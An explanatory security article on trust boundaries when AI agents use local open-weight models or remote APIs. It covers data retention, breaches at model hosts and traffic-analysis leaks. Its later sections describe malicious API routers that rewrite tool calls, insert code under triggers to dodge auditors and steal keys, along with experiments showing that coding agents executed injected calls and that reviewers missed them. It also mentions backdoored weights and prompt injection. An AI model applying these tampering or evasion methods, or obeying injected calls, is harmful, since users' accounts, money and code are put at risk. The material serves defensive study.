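# Local open-weight models and remote APIs as trust boundaries for AI agents with real permissions

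## What does it mean to trust the model behind an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. The agent works through the accounts and machine of the person who set it up. If it goes wrong, it can delete files, send messages or move money, whereas a faulty chatbot produces bad text. Whoever controls the model's output therefore has some control over those accounts.

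An agent can use a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers, reached over an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program uses another). Alternatively, the user can download a model that its developer has published and run it on their own computer. Running the model locally keeps the user's data on that computer, which is much of its appeal. But the downloaded model also comes from an outside developer, and the user gives it access to the same mailbox and passwords.

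### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. The program around it, called the *harness*, sends the model a request, reads the reply, performs the actions in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*). A *tool call* is the part of a reply that names a tool and gives its arguments, in a fixed format so that the harness can execute it.

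Suppose a small firm has a bookkeeping agent with a mailbox, a browser logged in to the firm's bank, a folder of invoices and a command line. These are the agent's *permissions*, meaning everything its actions can reach. The owner types an instruction to pay the invoices that fall due this week. The following then happens:

1. The harness builds the model's input from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the owner's message.
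2. The model returns either a message for the owner or a tool call. Here it returns a call that lists the files in the invoice folder.
3. The harness executes the call on the firm's computer, with the firm's access.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the input and sends all of it to the model again.

The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single instruction may lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each request repeats the previous one in full and adds the new material at the end, until the history grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. By the time the bookkeeping agent opens the bank's website, its input holds the owner's message, the list of files and the text of every invoice it has opened, so anyone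 who can read that one request can read the whole job so far.

A *computer-use agent* operates a computer as a person would, through screenshots, mouse, keyboard, browser or command line. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the version built on its Claude models, the model can request 17 kinds of action, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a point or typing a string. The customer's application performs these actions, and Claude never connects to the desktop directly. One reply may contain several actions, so the bookkeeping agent could click on the payee field, type an account number and press the confirm button before the model receives another screenshot. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to put the check before each action, not just before each reply.

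### From a corrupted output to a corrupted action

The loop is simple enough to write as three equations, here in a lightly simplified form of the notation that Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, use. Let *c* be the input at some step, *f* the model and *E* the part of the harness that executes calls. Then:

- *a* = *f*(*c*): the model turns the input into an action.
- *o* = *E*(*a*): the harness executes the action and observes a result.
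- *c*′ = *c* + (*a*, *o*): the action and its result join the input for the next step.

The owner's wishes appear only in *c*, but the executor *E* receives only *a*. If someone replaces *a* with a payment to a different account, the executor makes that payment, provided the call names a real tool and its arguments have the right form. The replacement could come from a *backdoor* in the model, which is hidden behaviour that somebody trained into it and that a particular input triggers. An intruder could also have altered the reply on the provider's server, or an intermediary could have rewritten it on the way. The harness receives the same call in every case. The closing message ("I have paid three invoices") does little to help the owner detect the change, since it comes from the same source as the bad payment.

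The amount of damage depends on the permissions. Calls run with the privileges of the harness, which are often those of the user, as Syros and colleagues observe. This is true of the agents that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, such as OpenClaw and Nanobot. People install these agents on their own machines, where they can use the command line, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts. Every component of such a harness has all of the harness's privileges, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one of them.

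Still, a tool call has no effect until the harness runs it. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision", and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own attack experiments: the harness may reject a well-formed malicious call or require someone to authorise it. Harnesses have two main ways to control calls. A sandbox limits what any action can reach, and approval rules determine which of the remaining actions can proceed without asking a person. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the two separately because they fail independently. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for coding agents, the harness looks up the agent's permissions in a record outside the conversation, because the conversation mixes the user's words with text from files and command output that anyone may have written.

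These controls exist, but not every agent has them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that some deployments put a sandbox or an approval step between the model and the computer, while others expose the machine to the model more or less directly. Existing controls also have gaps. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and tools from other suppliers have to provide their own limits. Joshi checked a self-built harness against a 30-item list and found that, of the nine items on permissions, three held, four failed and two went untested. This is only one harness, graded by its builder, but a builder who also wrote the list might be expected to do better than most.

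Even a carefully engineered harness also cannot distinguish a payment to the wrong account from a correct one by form alone. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make transfers, and a rule that allows transfers will allow the wrong ones too, unless something checks the account number against a record that the model did not supply.

### Trust, and three things to trust someone with

In computer security, to trust a component is to depend on it, whatever one's opinion of it, so that if the component fails, the system's protection fails too. Shostack + Friends' blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* connects "trust boundary" with the older term "trusted computing base", the set of functions on which everything else in a system depends. The firm in the example trusts its agent's model in this sense, whether or not it has thought about it.

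A *trust boundary* is a line in a system across which data or instructions pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from the W3C, which sets web standards, places the boundary wherever different authorities, privilege levels or assumptions meet. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation lets data cross the line safely. An agent has many trust boundaries. Web pages and emails cross one when the agent reads them, and they may carry a *prompt injection*, instructions that a stranger has planted hoping the model will follow them. The model's replies cross another. The boundaries that matter most when choosing a model are those between the user and whoever made the model, runs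 it or carries its messages.

One can depend on these parties for different things. Security engineers separate three, and Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attackers' goals in the same way:

- *Confidentiality* concerns who can read. An attacker who breaks it learns the firm's invoices and bank balance.
- *Integrity* concerns who can alter. An attacker who breaks it changes the account number on a payment.
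- *Availability* concerns who can stop or destroy. An attacker who breaks it wipes the invoice folder, or makes the agent useless on the day that taxes are due.

Privacy debates about AI services mostly concern confidentiality. For agents, integrity matters at least as much. Across the 116 papers in Chu's survey, integrity is the main target at every layer of the system, because agents cause harm by taking actions the user did not intend.

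### Four ways of supplying the model

A trained model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes these numbers for download, usually on a *model hub*, a public site such as Hugging Face. Each saved version of the weights is a *checkpoint*. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* reports that open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in data from April 2025. To count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system must also come with the code used to process its data and train it. Someone who downloads only the weights usually cannot repeat the training.

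A *local model* here means open weights running on hardware that the user or their organisation controls. A *remote model* runs on someone else's servers and answers through an API. Two intermediate arrangements are also common, which makes four for the bookkeeping agent.

The firm can call a provider's own API. The company that trained the model also runs it, receives every request and writes every reply.

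An agent can reach a model provider's API through an *API router*, an intermediary that offers many providers' models through one address and one bill. Requests to a provider normally travel over an encrypted connection that nobody in between can read. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) explains that a router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. The whole exchange, including any passwords, is plain text inside the router, and the agent cannot tell whether the reply it gets is the one the provider sent.

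It can use open weights that a third party hosts. The developer of the model then sees nothing, and the hosting company takes the provider's place. OpenClaw's *Local models* describes hosted versions of the open-weight models Kimi, GLM and MiniMax that a user can pin to servers in a chosen region, and presents this as a middle ground for people who want a hosted service but also some say over where their data goes. (These particular versions are on OpenRouter, a commercial router, so a user may well have a router and a host at once.)

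Finally, the firm can run open weights on its own machine.

| Arrangement | Who can read the agent's input | Who can change the agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The provider | The provider |
| API through a router | The router's operator and the provider | The router's operator and the provider |
| Open weights on a third party's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company, and anyone who trained or altered the weights before it loaded them |
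| Open weights on one's own machine | Nobody outside, as long as the machine is secure | Anyone who trained or altered the weights, or the files that come with them, before the download |

An intruder who breaks into any of these parties gains that party's powers, and in all four rows a stranger can try to influence the output by prompt injection. A provider, router or host can also cut off access by closing an account or withdrawing a model, but nobody can recall a model file already on the firm's disk.

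By the bottom of the table, the first column contains no outsiders, but the second still does. The parties in the second column have different kinds of power, though. A provider or router can read a customer's request and immediately alter that one reply. The publisher of a bad checkpoint has to build the misbehaviour in beforehand and, as Syros and colleagues stress, gives up all control on publication, including over who downloads the file and what harness they use.

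Published security designs differ in which of these parties they trust. *AlienLM* (2026), a method of disguising text before it goes to a provider, assumes that the provider may log and analyse what it receives but does not tamper with its answers. Xie and colleagues assume that the router is malicious but the provider and model behind it are honest. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) assumes that the cloud model may be cooperating fully with an attacker, and trusts an optional local model with the classified material. Syros and colleagues treat the local model itself as the attack.

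The last two positions are compatible because they concern different properties, confidentiality and integrity. Running a model locally is a good reason to let it see secrets, but not a reason to trust its output. These properties are separate only while the model's output can't be sent anywhere. Once an agent has real permissions, a single tool call can turn a loss of integrity into a loss of confidentiality. For example, a corrupted local model with access to the firm's invoices and to email could send the invoices to a stranger, despite the empty cell in the first column.

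### What "local" describes

The word "local" causes confusion because it may refer to the harness, the stored data or the model, and a product can be local in one respect and remote in another. Bolin introduces Codex CLI as a "local software agent". Its harness runs on the user's machine and edits files there, but it normally sends requests over the internet to a model at OpenAI, though the user can change the address. Anthropic likewise classes sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, as local when they execute on the user's machine, although the Claude model does not run there.

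OpenClaw is the clearest case, since many people think of it as the prime example of a local agent. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* states that session records, memory files and settings stay on the user's machine, but messages sent to model providers leave it. Many users evidently choose such providers. OpenRouter's public rankings page lists OpenClaw first among the applications that let OpenRouter track their usage, and every request in that count went to a model on someone else's servers.

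H Company's *Security and privacy*, which covers another desktop agent, gives a better rule of thumb: "the privacy boundary follows the model endpoint". The endpoint is the address to which the harness sends its requests. If that address is the user's own machine, H Company receives no task text or screenshots. If it is H Company's hosted service, the company receives whatever the task needs. Because the agent works by looking at the screen, this can include open documents, chats, account names and any visible password.

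The rule covers only what the model receives. A bookkeeping agent with a local model still sends its email through a mail provider and its payments through a bank. Similarly, according to OpenClaw, a local model keeps prompts on the machine, but a user who gives the agent orders over Slack or WhatsApp still sends them through that service's servers.

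## What does a remote provider learn from an agent, and what does a local model keep private?

A chatbot sends its provider roughly what the user typed, while the bookkeeping agent sends whatever appeared on the screen, in the files it opened and in the output of its commands. Nobody at the firm looked through most of this material before it was sent.

### One payment run in fifty steps

Suppose the agent pays the week's invoices in 50 steps and takes one screenshot at each. Its requests to the provider contain material of several kinds:

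| Material in the request | What it discloses in the payment run |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The firm's payment rules and the programs and accounts the agent can use |
| File listings and file contents | Suppliers, prices and bank details, plus the names of unrelated files in the same folder |
| Page text and email | Correspondence with suppliers, including the older messages quoted underneath |
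| Screenshots | The bank balance, recent transactions, other open tabs, any notification that pops up |
| Command output | User names, file paths and sometimes a password or key that a program prints in an error message |
| The model's earlier replies | Every amount and account number the agent has typed |

Files that the agent never opens stay on the machine. So does the firm's login to the bank, because the browser holds it and screenshots of the page don't show it. But a remote model must receive any password the agent has to type, because the password goes in the tool call, unless the harness inserts the real one after the model replies. H Company advises users of its desktop agent to close password managers, admin consoles and unrelated chats before a sensitive run.

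The amount of data sent grows quickly because each request repeats the previous ones. With one new screenshot per step, request number *k* carries *k* screenshots, and a run of *n* steps sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. A 50-step run sends 1,275 screenshots, only 50 of them distinct. Providers measure text and images in *tokens*, units about the size of a short word. Assuming the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the last request in that run holds 105,000 tokens and the whole run sends 2.8 million.

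A screenshot of the bank balance taken at step 5 is sent 46 times. A harness that keeps only the latest three screenshots would send it three times, and 147 screenshots in all. This trimming limits what an intruder can learn from any one request, but the provider still receives all 50 screenshots. Some APIs avoid the repetition by storing the history on the provider's side, which replaces the exposure from repeated transmission with exposure from storage.

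### What the providers keep

The main providers' business terms are fairly similar. The table gives the terms for API customers from OpenAI's data documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* pages. Under a *zero data retention* contract, the provider does not store prompts or replies after returning the reply.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
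|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Ordinary retention | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; one common interface also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | Deletion within 30 days |
| Zero retention | By approval, for eligible features | By arrangement, for eligible features and models |
| Exceptions even then | Images flagged as possible child abuse material; some flagged content, after written notice to the customer | Flagged content, for up to two years; legal requirements |

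A zero-retention contract covers only "eligible features", and agents may use features that are not eligible. Anthropic's computer-use tool is eligible because the customer's own software takes and stores the screenshots. Running code on Anthropic's servers is not eligible, and neither are its file storage and its connector to outside tools. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features. The request may succeed, and the feature's own rules then apply to the data, so a firm could lose part of its protection by adding one tool. For agents they host themselves, both companies keep the session state until the customer deletes it.

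OpenAI's exception for images explicitly includes screenshots sent by its computer-use tool. A classifier scans them on arrival, and OpenAI keeps any flagged images for manual review, regardless of the contract's terms. If the classifier flagged a screenshot by mistake, a person at OpenAI would therefore see what was on the firm's screen.

The terms for the strongest models changed twice in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt sent in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, for example when software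 has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Customers with strict confidentiality duties objected. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed in September with a similar one. In both designs, the record can be kept in storage that the customer controls while software searches it for patterns of misuse. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the content. Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them. Customers who have not adopted Anthropic's scheme still face the 30-day rule on its latest models unless Anthropic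 expressly exempts them.

These designs reduce how many copies exist and how many people can open them. The provider's systems still have access to the text, because the model must process a prompt to answer it and the monitoring software must scan it to find a pattern.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic likewise excludes its consumer plans, even for someone using Claude Code on their own computer. Business data can also be retained. If an organisation audits its staff's use of Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API, transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines are kept for six years by default, unless a zero-retention arrangement covers the session.

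Other providers vary widely. *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) describes services that openly charge less in exchange for the right to train on what customers send. It also warns that an agent can end up using such a service without any developer having chosen it. Morgan runs Ollama, which makes software for local models, and so has an interest in the comparison, but the warning is plausible given how many providers a router can reach.

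### Exposures on record

A court can override a provider's retention period. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic, but not API customers with zero-retention contracts, whose data OpenAI had not stored. The duty to preserve new data ended in late September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

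Breaches have exposed data more directly. At Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, an AI coding agent published one of the company's credentials in a public code repository. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider used the credential to download samples, stored in June and July, of customers' prompts to three models, and then tested the secrets found in them.

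Even a small sample of stored requests can expose data that an agent sends repeatedly. If a host stored a random 1% of requests, the screenshot that the bookkeeping agent sends 46 times would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁶) of being stored, compared with 3% if the agent sent it three times.

The best evidence on how often outsiders read prompts comes from an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and unique fake credentials. Some of the credentials were keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that anyone who tried such a key revealed which prompt they had read. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports breaches at three providers and services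 that ignored the zero-retention setting. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. Cornelißen adds that resellers were also reading prompts and passing them to other companies.

The router service OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. The experiment can only undercount the people reading prompts, because it detects those who use the secrets they find and misses those who only copy the prompts. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". A zero-retention contract cannot stop someone who reads prompts as they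 arrive.

Data can leak from a company the customer has never heard of. Fireworks AI, another host of models, disclosed its second security incident in November 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incident exposed some chats of people using the AI features of Notion, a note-taking application. In October, researchers at Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, an aggregator of AI services. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists private chats and business documents among the 17.6 million files it contained. More than 144,000 of the chat logs held personal information, though *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that nobody had confirmed malicious access.

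These leaks occurred at hosts and aggregators, not at the companies that train the best-known closed models. This does not prove that those companies are safe, but anyone who chooses an open-weight model for privacy and then rents it from a host risks the same kind of leak.

### What an eavesdropper can infer

Someone who can only watch the encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, also learns something. Encryption hides the content of a message but barely changes its length:

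size(encrypted) = size(original) + constant

Remote models usually stream their replies a few tokens at a time, so packet sizes and timing depend on the text. One early attack used this pattern to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, in encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question on that topic, repeated many times, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 models, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less. Padding the replies, grouping tokens and inserting extra packets each weakened the attack but didn't stop it.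 Providers introduced some countermeasures before the paper was published.

The researchers project that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of those conversations on 17 of the models without a single false alarm. This projection deserves some caution because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that found a tenth of the target conversations would raise about ten false alarms for every conversation it correctly flagged. Its results would still help someone decide whom to investigate, but they would be poor evidence against any particular person.

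Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because web searches, pauses for tools and bursts of code each have a different timing pattern. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of 50 remote agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy, and what kind of action the agent was performing with 94.1% accuracy. The researchers then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. The correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

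*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an eavesdropper could identify which of ten tasks a team of agents was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. The eavesdropper knew all ten tasks in advance and had example traffic for each, which made identification much easier than it would be on an open network. A realistic eavesdropper on the bookkeeping firm might work out that a finance agent runs every Friday, but would not get the account numbers.

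These researchers ran open-weight models on their own hardware and captured the traffic. The leak therefore comes from streaming over a network, regardless of who owns the server. A firm that runs a local model on one office machine and connects other computers to it produces the same traffic pattern on its internal network, where fewer people can observe it.

### What a local model keeps, and what still gets out

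When the model runs on the machine where the agent works, the model provider receives no data, so it has no prompts that a court could order it to preserve or a breach could expose. Replies also don't stream over a network where an outsider could watch them. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, Olejnik puts the case for local models in strong terms: "Your data never leaves your device. No third party can access it."

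A local model keeps its computation on the user's machine, but most agents still exchange data with outside services. A model that only summarises a document on disk can keep everything local. A bookkeeping agent still deals with the bank and the mail provider, and the internet provider can usually see which sites it contacts. If the agent looks up an unfamiliar supplier, the search engine receives the supplier's name and the supplier's site may record a visit. Observers may also be able to tell that an agent is doing the browsing, and Pouryousef and colleagues cite work in which encrypted traffic from model-driven browsing revealed broad characteristics of the user.

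The harness can send its own data, such as usage statistics and crash reports, whether the model is local or remote. In Claude Code, Anthropic's zero-retention contract does not cover usage statistics if the customer has turned on metrics logging. Someone who switches to a local model for privacy therefore needs to check the harness's settings as well as the model's address.

H Company's agent saves diagnostic files to disk that may contain the task text, screenshots, model outputs and tool results of each run. H Company does not upload these files, but it tells users to redact them before sharing and to change any password they publish by accident. A local run can therefore leave a more complete record than a remote run under a zero-retention contract, although the record is on the firm's own computer. Anyone who steals the laptop or infects it with malware could get all 50 screenshots from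 one folder.

A prompt injection can also make the agent send out anything it can read. If the agent can reach the internet, this risk is much the same whether the model runs locally or remotely.

### Splitting the work between two models

Many firms want to use a strong remote model without sending it their files, and hybrid designs try to make that possible. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes one that the AI search company Perplexity released for its agent, Computer, on September 1, 2026. A model in the cloud does the web research and long-range planning, and assigns work on private files to a smaller open-weight model on the user's Mac. Before anything goes to the cloud, a classifier on the Mac called the Privacy Gate scans it for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it finds any, the user decides whether to share that part or keep it local. An organisation can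 instead set one policy for all its staff, and can audit what left each device.

One of the available local models is Alibaba's Qwen. When Nuñez asked whether customers worried about giving a Chinese-developed model access to their machines, Perplexity's Jon Staff replied that the data stays on the computer. His answer addresses confidentiality but not integrity. For integrity, Staff pointed to the sandbox built into macOS.

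The cloud model decides what counts as sensitive when it assigns the work, the classifier decides when it flags a passage, and the user or administrator makes the final choice. But the user can only choose about passages that the classifier has flagged, so they cannot correct its misses. If the classifier catches 99% of sensitive passages and its errors are independent, it will catch all 100 sensitive passages in a long task only 37% of the time.

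A perfect detector of names and numbers would not solve the problem either, because information can be confidential without containing any. In Perplexity's demonstration, a lawyer's agent works on privileged files locally and sends only anonymised legal questions to the cloud. But anyone who follows the industry might guess the parties from a question about whether a buyer can abandon a merger after a failed safety inspection. The provider may also know which law firm is asking, because the request is tied to an account.

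In Microsoft's examples for Foundry Local, its software for running models on a user's own machine, the local model sends summaries to the cloud. One example describes the local agent as a trusted health coach who knows the user's medical history and tells the cloud agent only the minimum it needs. The cloud agent still receives the user's symptoms, which are also medical information. *Building a Privacy-First Hybrid AI Briefing Tool* (Stott, 2026) divides the work the same way for consultants' client documents. The minimum is hard to fix in advance because it depends on the next question. In practice the local model, usually the weaker of the two, decides what to send.

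Summaries that seem harmless one at a time can also together reveal private data. If the bookkeeping firm keeps its bank balance local and lets the remote planner ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the balance covers a given payment, each answer can still halve the range of possible balances. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one value from a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). An honest planner would have no reason to ask such a series of questions, but one under an attacker's control might. The firm could prevent this by listing beforehand which questions the local side will answer and how often, but the agent would then have to stop and ask a person whenever it needed to ask a question not on the list.

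## Can a compromised provider or intermediary make an agent act?

Yes, anyone who handles an agent's messages in readable form can usually change them, and the harness will execute a changed tool call as long as it has the right format. Researchers have caught a few API routers doing this. Providers have at least as much power over the reply, though the reports on the break-ins at model hosts described above mention stolen prompts and credentials, not altered tool calls.

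### Why encryption does not protect the reply

A router sits between two encrypted connections and handles the traffic as plain text, so encryption does not keep it out. An outside attacker would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to get the same access. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that the router's operator needs to do neither, because the user has made the router one end of the connection. The user agreed to let the router read the traffic but probably never thought about whether the router could also rewrite it.

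On a direct connection, encryption at least lets the harness verify that a tool call came from the provider. If the connection goes through a router, the harness can't verify that the call is the one the model produced, so the router can change the account number on a payment without changing the accompanying text.

The router can also use the customer's own key to send the altered draft back to the same model and have it rewrite the explanation to match. The logged text is then the model's own writing, so its style shows little sign of tampering. A statistical test that compares replies with the model's normal output flagged only 54% of the runs that Luo and colleagues altered this way.

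Xie and colleagues list four attacks that a router can carry out:

- It can rewrite a tool call.
- It can replace a software package in an install command with a malicious one that has a similar name. This gets past filters that check only web domains.
- It can tamper only under certain conditions, such as when a particular tool appears, so that an auditor sees honest behaviour.
- It can copy passwords and keys without altering anything.

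Many agents can use a router. Luo and colleagues counted 25 interactive agents and similar programs among OpenRouter's 60 most-used applications, and 23 of these accept the user's own key or a custom address. People use routers for convenience, to save money or to get around regional restrictions. ChinaTalk describes developers in China buying access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer there, on shopping sites such as Taobao. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, explains that some resellers fund their discounts by pooling keys, abusing free trials and sometimes paying with stolen credit cards. A reseller who cheats providers doesn't necessarily cheat customers, but the cheating is a reason to distrust someone who will be able to run commands on the customer's computer through the agent.

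### What researchers found in routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 routers bought from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They also planted their own credentials for malicious routers to find.

| What the router did | Number of routers |
|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
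| Used triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Used planted Amazon cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted private key | 1 |

About 2% of the routers tested inserted malicious code. This rate comes from the informal end of the market, so it is not a good estimate for large commercial routers. It may also be too low for the routers tested, since the test would have missed any router that inserts code only in response to some other trigger.

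Honest routers can expose their customers too. When Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers also set up poorly secured decoys, which attracted 2 billion tokens of traffic. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, and 401 sessions were already running in a mode that carries out actions without asking. Crosley notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the user chooses only the first router. That router may pass the request to a second one the user has never heard of.

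*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a smaller and more recent study, found no malicious code in 3,332 replies from 20 routers selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if 2% of all routers inserted code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such router about 65% of the time. The requests also might not have triggered a conditional attack, since they were harmless, separate questions about code and software setup, with no credentials in them and no tools in use.

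Four of the 20 routers returned tool calls when the request had explicitly disabled tools. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one router. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11–18 days later, there were none. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and the researchers could not determine whether the routers or something further upstream had caused them. Still, a harness that has disabled tools should discard any tool call it receives.

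Some companies avoid outside operators by running router software themselves. The most popular is LiteLLM, which had a bad year:

- In March, attackers published two malicious releases that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, recount.
- In June, Antipov (2026), in *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью*, reported a flaw that let an attacker replace the model's replies with their own code.
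- By September, decoy servers run by the security company Wiz had recorded live attacks on LiteLLM and on MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft and command execution among them.
- In October, Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two more serious flaws. Crosley covers eleven LiteLLM security advisories, one of them for a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send out its provider keys.

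A firm that runs its own router therefore no longer depends on a stranger's honesty, but it does depend on installing security updates promptly.

### Do agents carry out the altered calls?

Counting bad routers doesn't show what an agent does with a bad reply. To find out, Fu and colleagues built a router of their own and tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Each test had four steps:

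1. They recorded the model's replies while the agent fixed a real software bug.
2. They replayed the same replies to the agent, so that random variation in the model could not affect the result.
3. At one randomly chosen turn, they inserted one of 400 handwritten malicious tool calls. These ran hostile code, planted bugs, stole private data or installed bad packages.
4. They recorded whether the agent carried out the call.

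The researchers ran each configuration 1,200 times in total across three bugs. They disguised the malicious calls in four ways, from replacing the whole reply to regenerating it so that the call fitted in smoothly. No agent blocked any of the calls.

The first tests used each agent's most permissive mode, so this result is not very surprising, but the more restrictive modes blocked nothing either. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but the restriction is only an instruction to the model, so it does not stop a call that a router inserts after the model has replied. Other modes have a model review risky actions, but the review request went through the same router. Fu and colleagues did not test the mode in which a person approves each action, so the experiment does not show that human approval fails.

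The user might not notice anything wrong. The least disguised version of the attack lowered the share of bugs the agent fixed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In one run, the agent was correcting a rule in a code-checking tool when an inserted call, which triggered no review, made it download a script from the internet and run it.

Luo and colleagues tested a subtler attack, in which the router adds a security hole to a correct bug fix. In 60 runs on bugs in Django, a popular web framework, the code failed a hidden security test 69% of the time, compared with about 10% without tampering. The share that passed the ordinary public tests fell only from about 60% to 52%. On a set of smaller programming problems, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests had the security hole, so a developer relying on those tests would have accepted insecure code.

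Checks on the user's machine help somewhat. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a list of approved web domains and packages stopped 31–44% of the malicious calls. A second model, which reviewed each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router, stopped 39–64%, depending on the reviewer and how the malicious call was disguised. However, between 9% and 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless. According to Crosley, software that looks for anomalies in replies caught 89% of the plain injections in the study by Liu and colleagues and about half of the evasive ones.

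These checks would probably help the bookkeeping firm less, because a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment.

### The provider's own power over the reply

An agent that connects directly to the provider doesn't have to trust a router, but it still has to trust the provider. Encryption confirms that the reply came from the provider's server, which doesn't help if the problem is on that server. This could happen in several ways, some better documented than others.

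Thieves often steal customers' API keys, as the quick use of the leaked OpenAI key suggests. A stolen key lets the thief spend the owner's money but not change the replies the owner's agent receives. A credential stolen from the provider's staff could be far more dangerous.

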